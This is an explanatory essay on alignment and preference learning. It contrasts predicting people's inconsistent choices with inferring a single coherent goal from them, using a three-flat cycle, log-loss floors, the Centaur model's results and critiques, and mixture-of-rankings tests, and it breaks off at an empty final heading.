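# Predicting inconsistent people versus finding one coherent goal in their behaviour

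## Two questions about inconsistent behaviour

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. Nobody has written those values down in full, so many researchers try to learn about them from what people choose, what they say they want, and which of two answers they rate higher. But people are inconsistent. They answer the same question differently on different days, reverse a preference when someone rewords the options, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some researchers try to predict this behaviour, inconsistencies included. Others try to find a coherent goal in it that an AI system could pursue on people's behalf. An example with three flats shows that these are different tasks.

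A person is choosing between three flats, A, B and C. A researcher repeatedly offers her the flats two at a time and records which one she picks.

| Flats on offer | More frequent pick | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 70% |
| B or C | B | 70% |
| C or A | C | 70% |

If these percentages stay the same over time and no choice depends on the one before, no one can predict her choices better than a forecaster who uses these three numbers. A forecaster who always bets on the more frequent pick will still lose about three bets in ten, because her choices vary from one occasion to the next.

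No ranking of the flats matches all of her choices. The order A, B, C matches the first two rows of the table but not the third. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B also match two rows each, and the other three possible orders match only one.

The example raises two questions. Can a model give the right probability for each thing a person might do in a described situation? And does the person's behaviour imply a single coherent goal that an AI system could adopt?

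The choices among the three flats can be predicted, but no single coherent goal fits them. A predictive model can treat each pair of flats as a separate case, so writing 70% in the first row doesn't restrict the other two. Under a single goal, each flat has a fixed value regardless of the alternative, so the three comparisons must be consistent with one another. A perfect predictor can therefore exist where no such goal does. A formal choice model can also preserve the circular pattern. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) presents one, based on majority voting across three dimensions, that can reproduce any pairwise probabilities on three options.

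Choices like hers do seem to occur. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites reports of cyclic choice from Tversky's work of 1969 onward, but notes a debate about how common it is. Cycles can arise when different features decide different comparisons, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) suggests. Suppose the rents are 900 for A, 950 for C and 1,000 for B, and she notices a difference of 100 but not one of 50. Rent then favours A over B and doesn't affect the other two comparisons. If noise similarly favours B over C and affects only that comparison, and daylight favours C over A and affects only that one, she will tend to choose in a cycle without ever being careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has a similarly structured example about boxes of Christmas ornaments.

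None of this shows what she actually prefers, though. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) shows that when choice is partly random, choice data alone cannot distinguish a large class of models with circular preferences from a model of transitive random choice. So the example needs only a cycle in her choices, whether or not her preferences are also circular.

### Some terms

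A person's policy is a rule that specifies what they would do in every situation they could face. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, where a policy usually assigns probabilities to actions. For the three pairs of flats, the person's policy is the table above.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In the simplest version only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 0 express the same preferences. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preferences can have this kind of utility function only if they are transitive and complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options. Her more frequent picks among the flats are not transitive, so no utility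 function u fits them. It would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together make u(A) greater than itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer, from someone's behaviour, the reward that the behaviour serves. A reward here is a number attached to taking an action in a situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast inverse reinforcement learning with imitation learning, which learns the policy from examples without assuming that the person chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning must assume something about how behaviour relates to reward, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this requirement as one of the field's core challenges.

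Rawat and Rust describe a trick that shows how little a good fit can mean. They define the reward for each action in each situation as the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. Under the standard formula for turning rewards into choice probabilities (exponentiating each reward, then dividing by the total), this "reward" reproduces anyone's behaviour exactly. In the flats example, choosing A over B gets a reward of log 0.7, about −0.36, while choosing A over C gets log 0.3, about −1.20. The fit is perfect, but flat A has two different values depending on which flat it is compared with. These rewards only restate the table of choices in different units, so an AI system would learn nothing from them about how good flat A is for her.

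The two questions are related, because economists often infer preferences in order to make better predictions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been high and have varied so little that it is hard to tell from past behaviour what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to compute how buyers would behave under other tax rates. Where this works, inferring people's goals helps to predict their behaviour in conditions that nobody has observed. But the method assumes that people's choices maximise an expected reward, and that assumption is in doubt for someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

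A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons that gives each AI output a single score. It is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect people's preferences between outputs and train the reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The scores have the form of a utility function over outputs.

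### Four meanings of "consistent"

Much of the confusion between predicting behaviour and finding a goal in it comes from the word "consistent". The literature uses it to describe people, sets of choices, models and statistical methods, with a different meaning for each.

In everyday speech, a consistent person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The flat-hunter isn't very consistent in this sense. If she chooses between flats A and B twice, the chance that she picks the same one both times is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin each time.

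Economists and decision theorists usually mean instead that a person's choices fit one ranking. Since real choices vary, the condition has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity, the most lenient version in common use, requires that a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines this condition and two stricter ones, and equates the weak version with ordinary transitivity, where "prefers" means "picks at least half the time". The flat-hunter picks A over C only 30% of the time, so she fails even the weak version.

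Whether a person repeats her choices and whether those choices fit a ranking are separate questions. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time repeats herself perfectly, but her choices fit no ranking. Someone who picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60% fits the ranking A, B, C, but her choices are barely more repeatable than coin flips. A remedy for noise, such as asking many times and taking the majority answer, does not remove a cycle, and with the flat-hunter it makes the cycle clearer.

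A model's probabilities are consistent in another sense when they do not contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster predicts a person choosing between A and B, and puts the chance that she picks A at 70% and the chance that she picks B at 50%. These can't both be right, because she picks exactly one, so the chances must add up to 100%. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey pointed out that anyone with beliefs like this will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Here the forecaster would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she picks A and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she picks B, spending $1.20 to get back $1.

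The table for the three flats contains no such contradiction. Each row describes a different occasion, and its probabilities add up, with 70% for one flat and 30% for the other. If the researcher offers each pair once, the chance of seeing all three frequent picks is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a stamp-collector to explain why cycles look irrational. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes, so a dealer can lead her round the cycle and collect ten cents at every step. The collector loses money (given some assumptions about how she weighs stamps against cash, which critics dispute), but a forecaster can accurately predict every one of her trades without losing any.

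In statistics, "consistent" describes methods. An estimator, a procedure for working out an unknown quantity from data, is consistent if its results approach the truth as the data grow. One can estimate how often the person picks A over B by counting her choices. With 100 observed choices, the count will typically miss the true rate of 70% by about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Counting is a consistent estimator even though the person is inconsistent, so the estimate of how often her choices go in circles also improves with more data.

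However, an estimator can be consistent for the policy without being consistent for the reward. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards can be recovered only with extra assumptions, such as knowing in advance the reward of one reference action in every situation. They add that if such an assumption is false, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the policy perfectly. More observations of the same kind do not correct this error.

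So a paper may describe a model of human choice as consistent because the model's probabilities cohere or its estimates converge. Both hold for the three flats. But as the flat-hunter shows, this doesn't mean that the people in the data repeat their choices or have preferences that fit one ranking.

### Where the distinction enters alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, separates the two questions in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post that was on the Alignment Forum by November 2018. He considers a natural plan for controlling AI, in which the system observes what users do and say, infers their preferences, and acts on them. He then assumes unlimited computation and a complete lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task, which he regards as wide open, is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable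 approximation to what that human wants."

Christiano puts it this way because he expects that "business as usual" progress in AI will probably make it possible to predict people relatively well. He therefore cares most about the residual, which is what alignment needs beyond what people must learn anyway to build capable AI. His argument rests on the need to say which of a person's choices are mistakes. It doesn't depend on his forecast, which could have turned out wrong, because he grants perfect prediction at the outset.

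The flats are a small example of his problem. The relevant part of the policy has three rows, all of them known. Suppose an AI system has to rent one of the flats for her. Each flat wins one comparison by 70 to 30 and loses the other by the same margin, so no rule that uses only these numbers can favour A, B or C. The system could ask her to choose among all three at once, or to think it over. Using her answer would mean adding new evidence and deciding to trust it over her pairwise choices.

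Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?*, from the same series of posts, names the stronger aim. Ambitious value learning means learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, so that an AI system can maximise it and do better for people than they could do themselves. Imitation could at best match them. In the comments, one person responded to the objection that people have no true utility function because they contradict themselves. He or she argued that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ordering does. Another commenter objected that "best" is a normative term here, and that he did not know how to make it precise. His objection seems right as far as behaviour goes, because the argument assumes an ordering that the flat-hunter's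 choices don't provide and that would have to come from another source.

The disagreement continues in Großmann (2026), *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which argues that alignment is not well defined because it presumes a sufficiently stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values. Großmann separates the normative problem of what an AI system's target should be from the epistemic problem of knowing what people want and what actions will lead to. He adds a dynamic problem, which is that the target can change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. If he is right that the target is unstable, an attempt to find one fixed goal is less likely to succeed. People could still be predictable, though, because a person with conflicting values may act on each of them in the same proportions week after week.

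## Building and scoring a model that predicts inconsistent choices

If a forecaster gives a flat-hunter a 70% chance of choosing flat A and the flat-hunter chooses B, the forecast may still have been exactly right, so one choice is weak evidence of its quality. Researchers therefore score a model over many choices and compare its average score with the best possible average.

A researcher describes a situation, in words or as a list of features, and the model gives a probability for each thing the person might do. The person then chooses, and the researcher scores the model on the probability it gave to that choice. The researcher has to keep these test choices out of the training data, or a model could do well by memorising them. Finally, the researcher compares the average score with the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how much people's answers to identical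 questions vary.

### Log loss and its floor

The usual score is log loss. For each choice, it is the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability the model gave to what the person did. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A forecaster who puts 70% on A loses 0.515 bits if the flat-hunter takes A and 1.737 bits if she takes B. She takes A 70% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.881 bits per choice. The other two pairs have the same percentages, so forecasting those percentages gives the same expected loss, and any other forecast gives a higher one.

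| Probability put on her more frequent pick | Expected log loss (bits) | Excess over the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.103 | 0.222 |
| 99% | 2.003 | 1.122 |

The forecasters who give 70%, 90% and 99% all predict the same flat and are right 70% of the time, so they have the same accuracy. On log loss, the two overconfident forecasters score worse than someone who gives 50% every time.

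A little algebra shows why 0.881 is a floor. Let p be the true probability that she takes A, and q the forecast. The expected loss is

p log(1/q) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − q)).

Since log(1/q) equals log(1/p) + log(p/q), and likewise for the other term, this splits into two parts:

[p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p))] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how unpredictable she is. It doesn't contain q, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second bracket is the model's own error, called relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Expected log loss is therefore the person's unpredictability plus the model's error, and the noise ceiling on performance becomes a floor when the score is a loss. For the flats, the floor is 0.881 bits, and the corresponding ceiling on accuracy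 is 70%.

The floor depends on what the description of the situation includes. Suppose the flat-hunter picks C over A 90% of the time on sunny days and 50% of the time on dull ones, and half the days are sunny. A forecaster who doesn't know the weather sees her pick C 70% of the time and can't get below 0.881 bits on that pair. One who knows the weather can reach about 0.73 bits. Apparent noise in her choices may be the effect of something nobody recorded.

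### Asking the same question twice

Nobody knows a real person's true percentages, so the standard method is to ask the same question again. If someone picks A with probability p each time, independently, her two answers agree with probability r = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for the larger of the two possible values gives p = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. For the flat-hunter, whose answers agree 58% of the time, this gives the original 70%.

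Predicting that she will repeat her last choice is right 58% of the time, while always predicting her more frequent pick is right 70% of the time. A model's accuracy can therefore exceed 100% when it is reported as a fraction of the person's own repeatability. On that scale, the best possible forecast for the flats would score 70/58, or about 121%.

The formula also makes assumptions that can fail. People will look more predictable than they are if they remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, and noisier if they have changed their minds in between. Pooling different questions can also make the ceiling too high. Suppose a person always answers half the questions the same way and answers the other half by coin flip. Her answers agree 75% of the time overall, from which the formula gives a ceiling of about 85%, but the best possible accuracy is 75%.

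*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) took several of these precautions. The researchers asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Each participant was asked to judge 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats. Many participants dropped out, and the analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half the questions.

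On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. They did so less often on the controversial pairs in the second study.

| Controversial pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on these pairs, and 5 to 10% of the time on the corresponding pairs in the first study. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%.) Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. If anything, these figures understate how inconsistent people are, because the "usual" answer is whichever one came up more often. A fair coin tossed ten times will show its more frequent side about 62% of the time on average,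 rather than 50%.

The table also shows how much knowing the person improves prediction. On the second pair, a forecaster who knows only the group's majority answer can be right about 53% of the time, compared with about 86% for one who knows each participant's usual answer. A model that gave every simulated person the majority answer would match the group's favourite but still get nearly half of the individual answers wrong. Its simulated people would also never disagree with each other, although the real ones split almost evenly. A good match to group averages therefore isn't evidence that a digital twin, a model meant to answer as one particular person would, has captured that person.

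Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. On all three controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer (on the second pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used those weights to compute a priority score for every patient. Participants wavered more when the two patients' scores were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. A predictive model can therefore learn which choices will be hard to predict, as well as which way they tend to go.

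A person's answers to individual pairs might change even if their general approach stays the same. To check, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed 80% of the time on average. In the same test, models trained on artificial answers from a rule that never varied agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from fitting a model to 60 answers. The remaining nine points or so are a better guide to how much the people changed.

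These results come from small samples answering stylised questions, but they fit with findings on other moral judgements. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20% of participants switched sides between occasions.

A good model of people should give probabilities near 50% where they waver. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models with people on similar kidney decisions, some of which people preferred to leave undecided. Fine-tuning (further training on human answers) brought the models closer to people's choices and made them indecisive more often, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. The paper's fine-tuning aimed at single answers, and it suggests training models to match the full distribution of human choices instead. Log loss on individual choices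 already rewards this, as the decomposition above shows, if the training data include the wavering.

### How much of the predictable part a model captures

A raw score is hard to interpret without its floor. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of 55% accuracy, which would be striking for stock prices and terrible for the movement of the Earth. They propose a measure called completeness:

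completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. A model that does no better than that rule is 0% complete, and one that reaches the floor is 100% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the floor with table lookup. They use one part of the data to find the best prediction for each distinct situation, then test those predictions on the rest. This method assumes nothing about how people choose, but it needs many observations of each situation.

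Raw error can be misleading. In their results, cumulative prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice, had a mean squared error of 67.38 when predicting how people value money lotteries. But it was 95% complete, so almost all of the remaining error was variation that the description of the lottery couldn't explain. A better model of the same features would hardly help, so researchers should look for new information about the person or the situation. The best model they used for the mistakes people make when trying to produce random sequences was only 24% complete, so a better model could predict much more from the same data. A 2025 review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the same split across the field, with some economic models nearly complete and others far behind machine learning.

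For the flats, the naive forecaster loses 1 bit per choice and the best one loses 0.881. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Boerstler and colleagues used a version of it to estimate their participants' weights. Because the cycle is symmetrical, the model fits best when it gives all three flats equal scores. It then predicts 50% for every pair and loses 1 bit per choice, so it is 0% complete. A looser model could keep the ranking A, B, C and set a separate probability for each pair, as long as the higher-ranked flat never falls below 50%. It would predict the correct probabilities for the first two pairs and 50% for the third, which would make it two-thirds complete. Only a model that can represent the cycle can reach 100%. With real data, a pattern of scores like this would hint at a cycle, but a proper test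 has to allow for chance.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a model's completeness depends on the features researchers measure and the experiments they run. A model can also score highly on completeness just because it is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. *Theory as data compression* (2026) sets out a companion measure, restrictiveness, which researchers assess by trying to fit the model to artificial datasets. A restrictive model fits most of them badly, so its success with human data is informative. The log-probability "rewards" that Rawat and Rust describe are 100% complete but not at all restrictive, because they fit any behaviour.

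### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, the most discussed recent attempt at a general predictor, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. The experiments include tests of gambling, memory, learning and planning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict the choices in these transcripts. The training left the model's original parameters unchanged and adjusted only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

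For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average log loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that cognitive scientists had designed for particular tasks. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice that people actually made, and the others assigned 56 to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

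That comparison slightly favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas researchers normally fit such models to each person separately. Centaur reads the person's whole session up to the current choice and can pick up individual habits. The 0.44 also doesn't show how much predictable behaviour Centaur leaves unpredicted. Binz and colleagues include a supplementary noise-ceiling analysis, but their headline result compares Centaur with other models. Table lookup is not much help for estimating this, because in a learning task nearly every participant has a different history by the tenth choice, so the same situation hardly ever recurs.

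They then tested Centaur on situations outside the training data. One was a planning task whose story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets. Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. Another was a game with three slot machines, where the training data had included versions with two machines and with more than three, but not with exactly three. Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model, though the specialised model had to use parameters from a two-machine game.

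The third was logical reasoning with questions based on the Law School Admission Test, a domain that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of training. Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's 1.92. Questions on that test normally have five possible answers. If the experiment kept that format, assigning each answer a 20% probability would have given a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. So the improvement over Llama doesn't show that Centaur could anticipate people's answers in this domain. Binz and colleagues report good results on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

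### Where the predictions break down

For all the scores above, Centaur predicted only the next choice, from the person's actual choices so far. Simulating a person is harder, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. This matters a lot when people learn as they go. It doesn't matter with the flats, because no choice there depends on the one before, and the right three percentages are enough to produce a convincing fake record.

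In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) give the example of two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap without warning. People usually take several trials to notice and then switch. A model that predicts each person will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, because people usually do. But when the model runs on its own previous choices instead of a person's, it tends to stay on the first machine long after the odds have swapped.

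When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur in this way, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted single choices less well but produced a more natural reversal. The benchmark here was data from a simple learning model, where the true behaviour is known, rather than from human participants. The second task used human data. People explore more in this task when they have more choices left to make. Centaur predicted their individual choices about as well as a specialised model but did not reproduce this pattern when it ran alone.

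Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite about the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. The two teams looked at different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement, since different sequences of choices can earn similar totals, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Anyone using Centaur as a stand-in for people would need to check that it reproduces the specific pattern they care about.

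Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants work out a hidden sorting rule and then notice when it changes. A specialised model beat Centaur at predicting the next choice and at simulating whole sessions, and Centaur made far more errors than people do. This is evidence against the broadest reading of Binz and colleagues' results, that Centaur transfers to any experiment someone can write down.

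Another check is to remove the information that people rely on. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks where Centaur had done best and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what happened. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A person following that order would press J every time, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices. In both versions, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur beat those models on two tasks.

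Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses, and doesn't really understand the tasks. This is less of a problem for forecasting, because past choices are legitimate evidence about the next one, and Centaur did predict significantly better with the full instructions than without them. But the cues come from people who were following the original instructions. A model that relies on them will make wrong predictions when the instructions change and people respond to the change, and forecasters often most want to predict such cases. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not responded to questions about the study by publication.

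### Behaviour without cognition

Several groups of cognitive scientists object to Centaur on other grounds, accepting that it predicts well but denying that it is a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that it has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) cites critics who say, for example, that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it.

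Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". A theory of cognition explains behaviour by proposing mechanisms, which rule out some results. No serious theory of memory, they note, would allow people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's method could probably learn to predict such data if someone supplied it. The objection that Centaur rules out too little is plausible given its size, since the underlying model has 70 billion parameters and the training data contain about 10 million choices.

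Binz and colleagues have some counterevidence. In one experiment, participants predicted either human players or an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur was 64% accurate for the humans and 35% for the artificial player, and the original participants had also predicted the humans more accurately. So the trained model doesn't fit everything equally well. But Orr and colleagues' point is about what the method could have learned from other data, which this experiment can't settle.

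Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's internal activity predicts human brain scans better than Llama's does. But Orr and colleagues think the match reflects the structure of the task, which any system that predicts the task well will pick up. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested this kind of argument on one of the planning tasks. They gave other language models a description of the task's structure but no task-specific training. Some of these predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and models without task-specific training also reached high agreement with brain activity. If such different systems can all match people this closely, the match doesn't show which mechanism people use.

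The best answer to the charge that prediction explains nothing may be a case study in Binz and colleagues' own paper. Participants chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that participants counted the positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert in a tie. As a formal model, this strategy scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit (lower is better) that penalises extra parameters. Centaur scored 72.5, so the strategy was evidently missing something predictable. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy missed, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations lowered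 the score to 71.7 and kept the model easy to understand. Centaur estimated how much of the behaviour was predictable, much as table lookup does for Fudenberg and colleagues, and the researchers used that to find the explanation themselves.

The dispute is partly about what Binz and colleagues claimed. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that an early version of the Binz paper called Centaur a unified model of cognition and that the published version is more cautious. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) most clearly separates the question of whether Centaur is a general model of cognition from the question of how well it predicts behaviour. It argues that Centaur isn't a general model because it performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about someone else's behaviour. It also praises how well Centaur does that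 task, and treats this as consistent with the criticism.

For someone who only wants forecasts, the missing mechanism matters mainly outside the range of the data. Orr and colleagues recommend Centaur for uses where errors do little harm, or where conditions are stable and little depends on extrapolation. An AI system that acts for people will sometimes put them in situations that no experiment has covered, and a low log loss on past experiments is much weaker evidence that its predictions are right in those situations.

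## Testing whether the choices fit one goal

Predicting someone's choices perfectly doesn't show whether those choices serve a single goal. Researchers usually test this by checking whether any ranking of the options could have produced the choices. The result depends on how much variation they allow. The strictest test allows one ranking and no errors. The Bradley–Terry model keeps one ranking but adds random error, and mixture models let the ranking change from one occasion to the next.

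### One ranking, with and without error

Someone who always followed one ranking would pick the same flat from a given pair every time. The flat-hunter fails this test, and so would most participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study. Measuring how well a ranking predicts her choices is still useful. The order A, B, C correctly predicts 70% of her choices between A and B, 70% between B and C, and 30% between C and A. If the researcher offers each pair equally often, the order is right 56.7% of the time overall. No other order does better, but always predicting her more common choice in each pair would achieve the maximum accuracy of 70%.

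In the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, the scores are utilities, written u, and the formula is

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap of one unit gives 73%, so the model predicts more errors when two options are close in value. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of picking A over B equals u(A) − u(B). For three flats, the differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) add up to zero, so the three log-odds must as well. The flat-hunter's log-odds are each log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and they add up to 2.54 rather than zero.

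The best the model can do is to match how often each flat wins overall, which is half the time if the researcher offers each pair equally often. That is why the fitted model gives all three flats the same utility and loses 1 bit per choice. (Unequal sampling changes the utilities, which matters for reward models.)

People with a clear ranking can fail this test too. If someone picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, she should pick A over C 69% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If she does so only 60% of the time, her choices still favour the order A, B, C, but the model doesn't describe her errors correctly. A poor fit alone therefore isn't evidence of a cycle. Weak stochastic transitivity avoids this problem because it requires only that the more frequent picks fit a ranking.

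### A mixture of rankings

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a fictional student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to choose from. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) in 20 cases out of 30, the library over the coffee shop (C) in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 out of 30. These choices form a cycle, so Jim wonders whether she is rational. She picks whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and the order by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up the days.

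This is the individual version of Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with coherent rankings produce a circular majority. Models that allow for it, called mixture models or random utility models, assume that on each occasion the person has one ranking, drawn from some distribution, and follows it without error.

For three options, a simple test shows whether any such mixture can fit. Take the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". No ranking can make all three true, because that would be a cycle, or all three false, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. The average over any mixture of rankings must also lie between one and two, so

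1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

If the three probabilities satisfy this condition, some mixture reproduces them exactly. Regenwetter and colleagues write the condition as a set of "triangle inequalities" and note that these remain a complete test for up to five options.

| Person | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Do the more frequent picks fit a ranking? | Can a mixture fit? |
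|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flat-hunter | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.1 | No | No |
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| A milder flat-hunter | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | Yes | No |

The milder flat-hunter might rank the flats A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B on 80% of occasions, and use one of the other three rankings on the remaining 20%, with the rankings in each group equally common. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. So a cycle in someone's choices doesn't rule out a coherent goal at each moment, although the goal may differ from one moment to the next.

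The original flat-hunter is just outside the range. The closest mixture gives a probability of two thirds for each pair, as Jim's adviser does. Its loss is 0.885 bits per choice, compared with the floor of 0.881, and it scores 97% on the completeness scale from the previous section. A researcher who looked only at predictive scores would probably conclude that the mixture was right and the small gap was due to noise.

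Detecting the difference also takes a lot of data. With 20 offers of each pair, a typical number in experiments, the flat-hunter's observed sum could easily fall anywhere from about 1.75 to 2.45. A standard test would need nearly 400 offers of each pair to detect her violation four times out of five.

Bob's adviser, another character in the same story, is the opposite case. His more frequent picks fit the order A, B, C. But if he prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, he must hold both preferences, and so prefer A to C, on at least 80%. He picks A over C only 70% of the time, so no mixture of rankings fits his choices.

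He could still have a single goal if he makes mistakes. If he always ranks the places A, B, C but picks the wrong one 30% of the time between A and C and 10% of the time on the other two pairs, he would make exactly these choices. Mistakes of this kind can't explain the flat-hunter's choices, provided they are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time. They would pull each percentage towards 50%, so without them her percentages would add up to more than 2.1.

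### Do people really choose in cycles?

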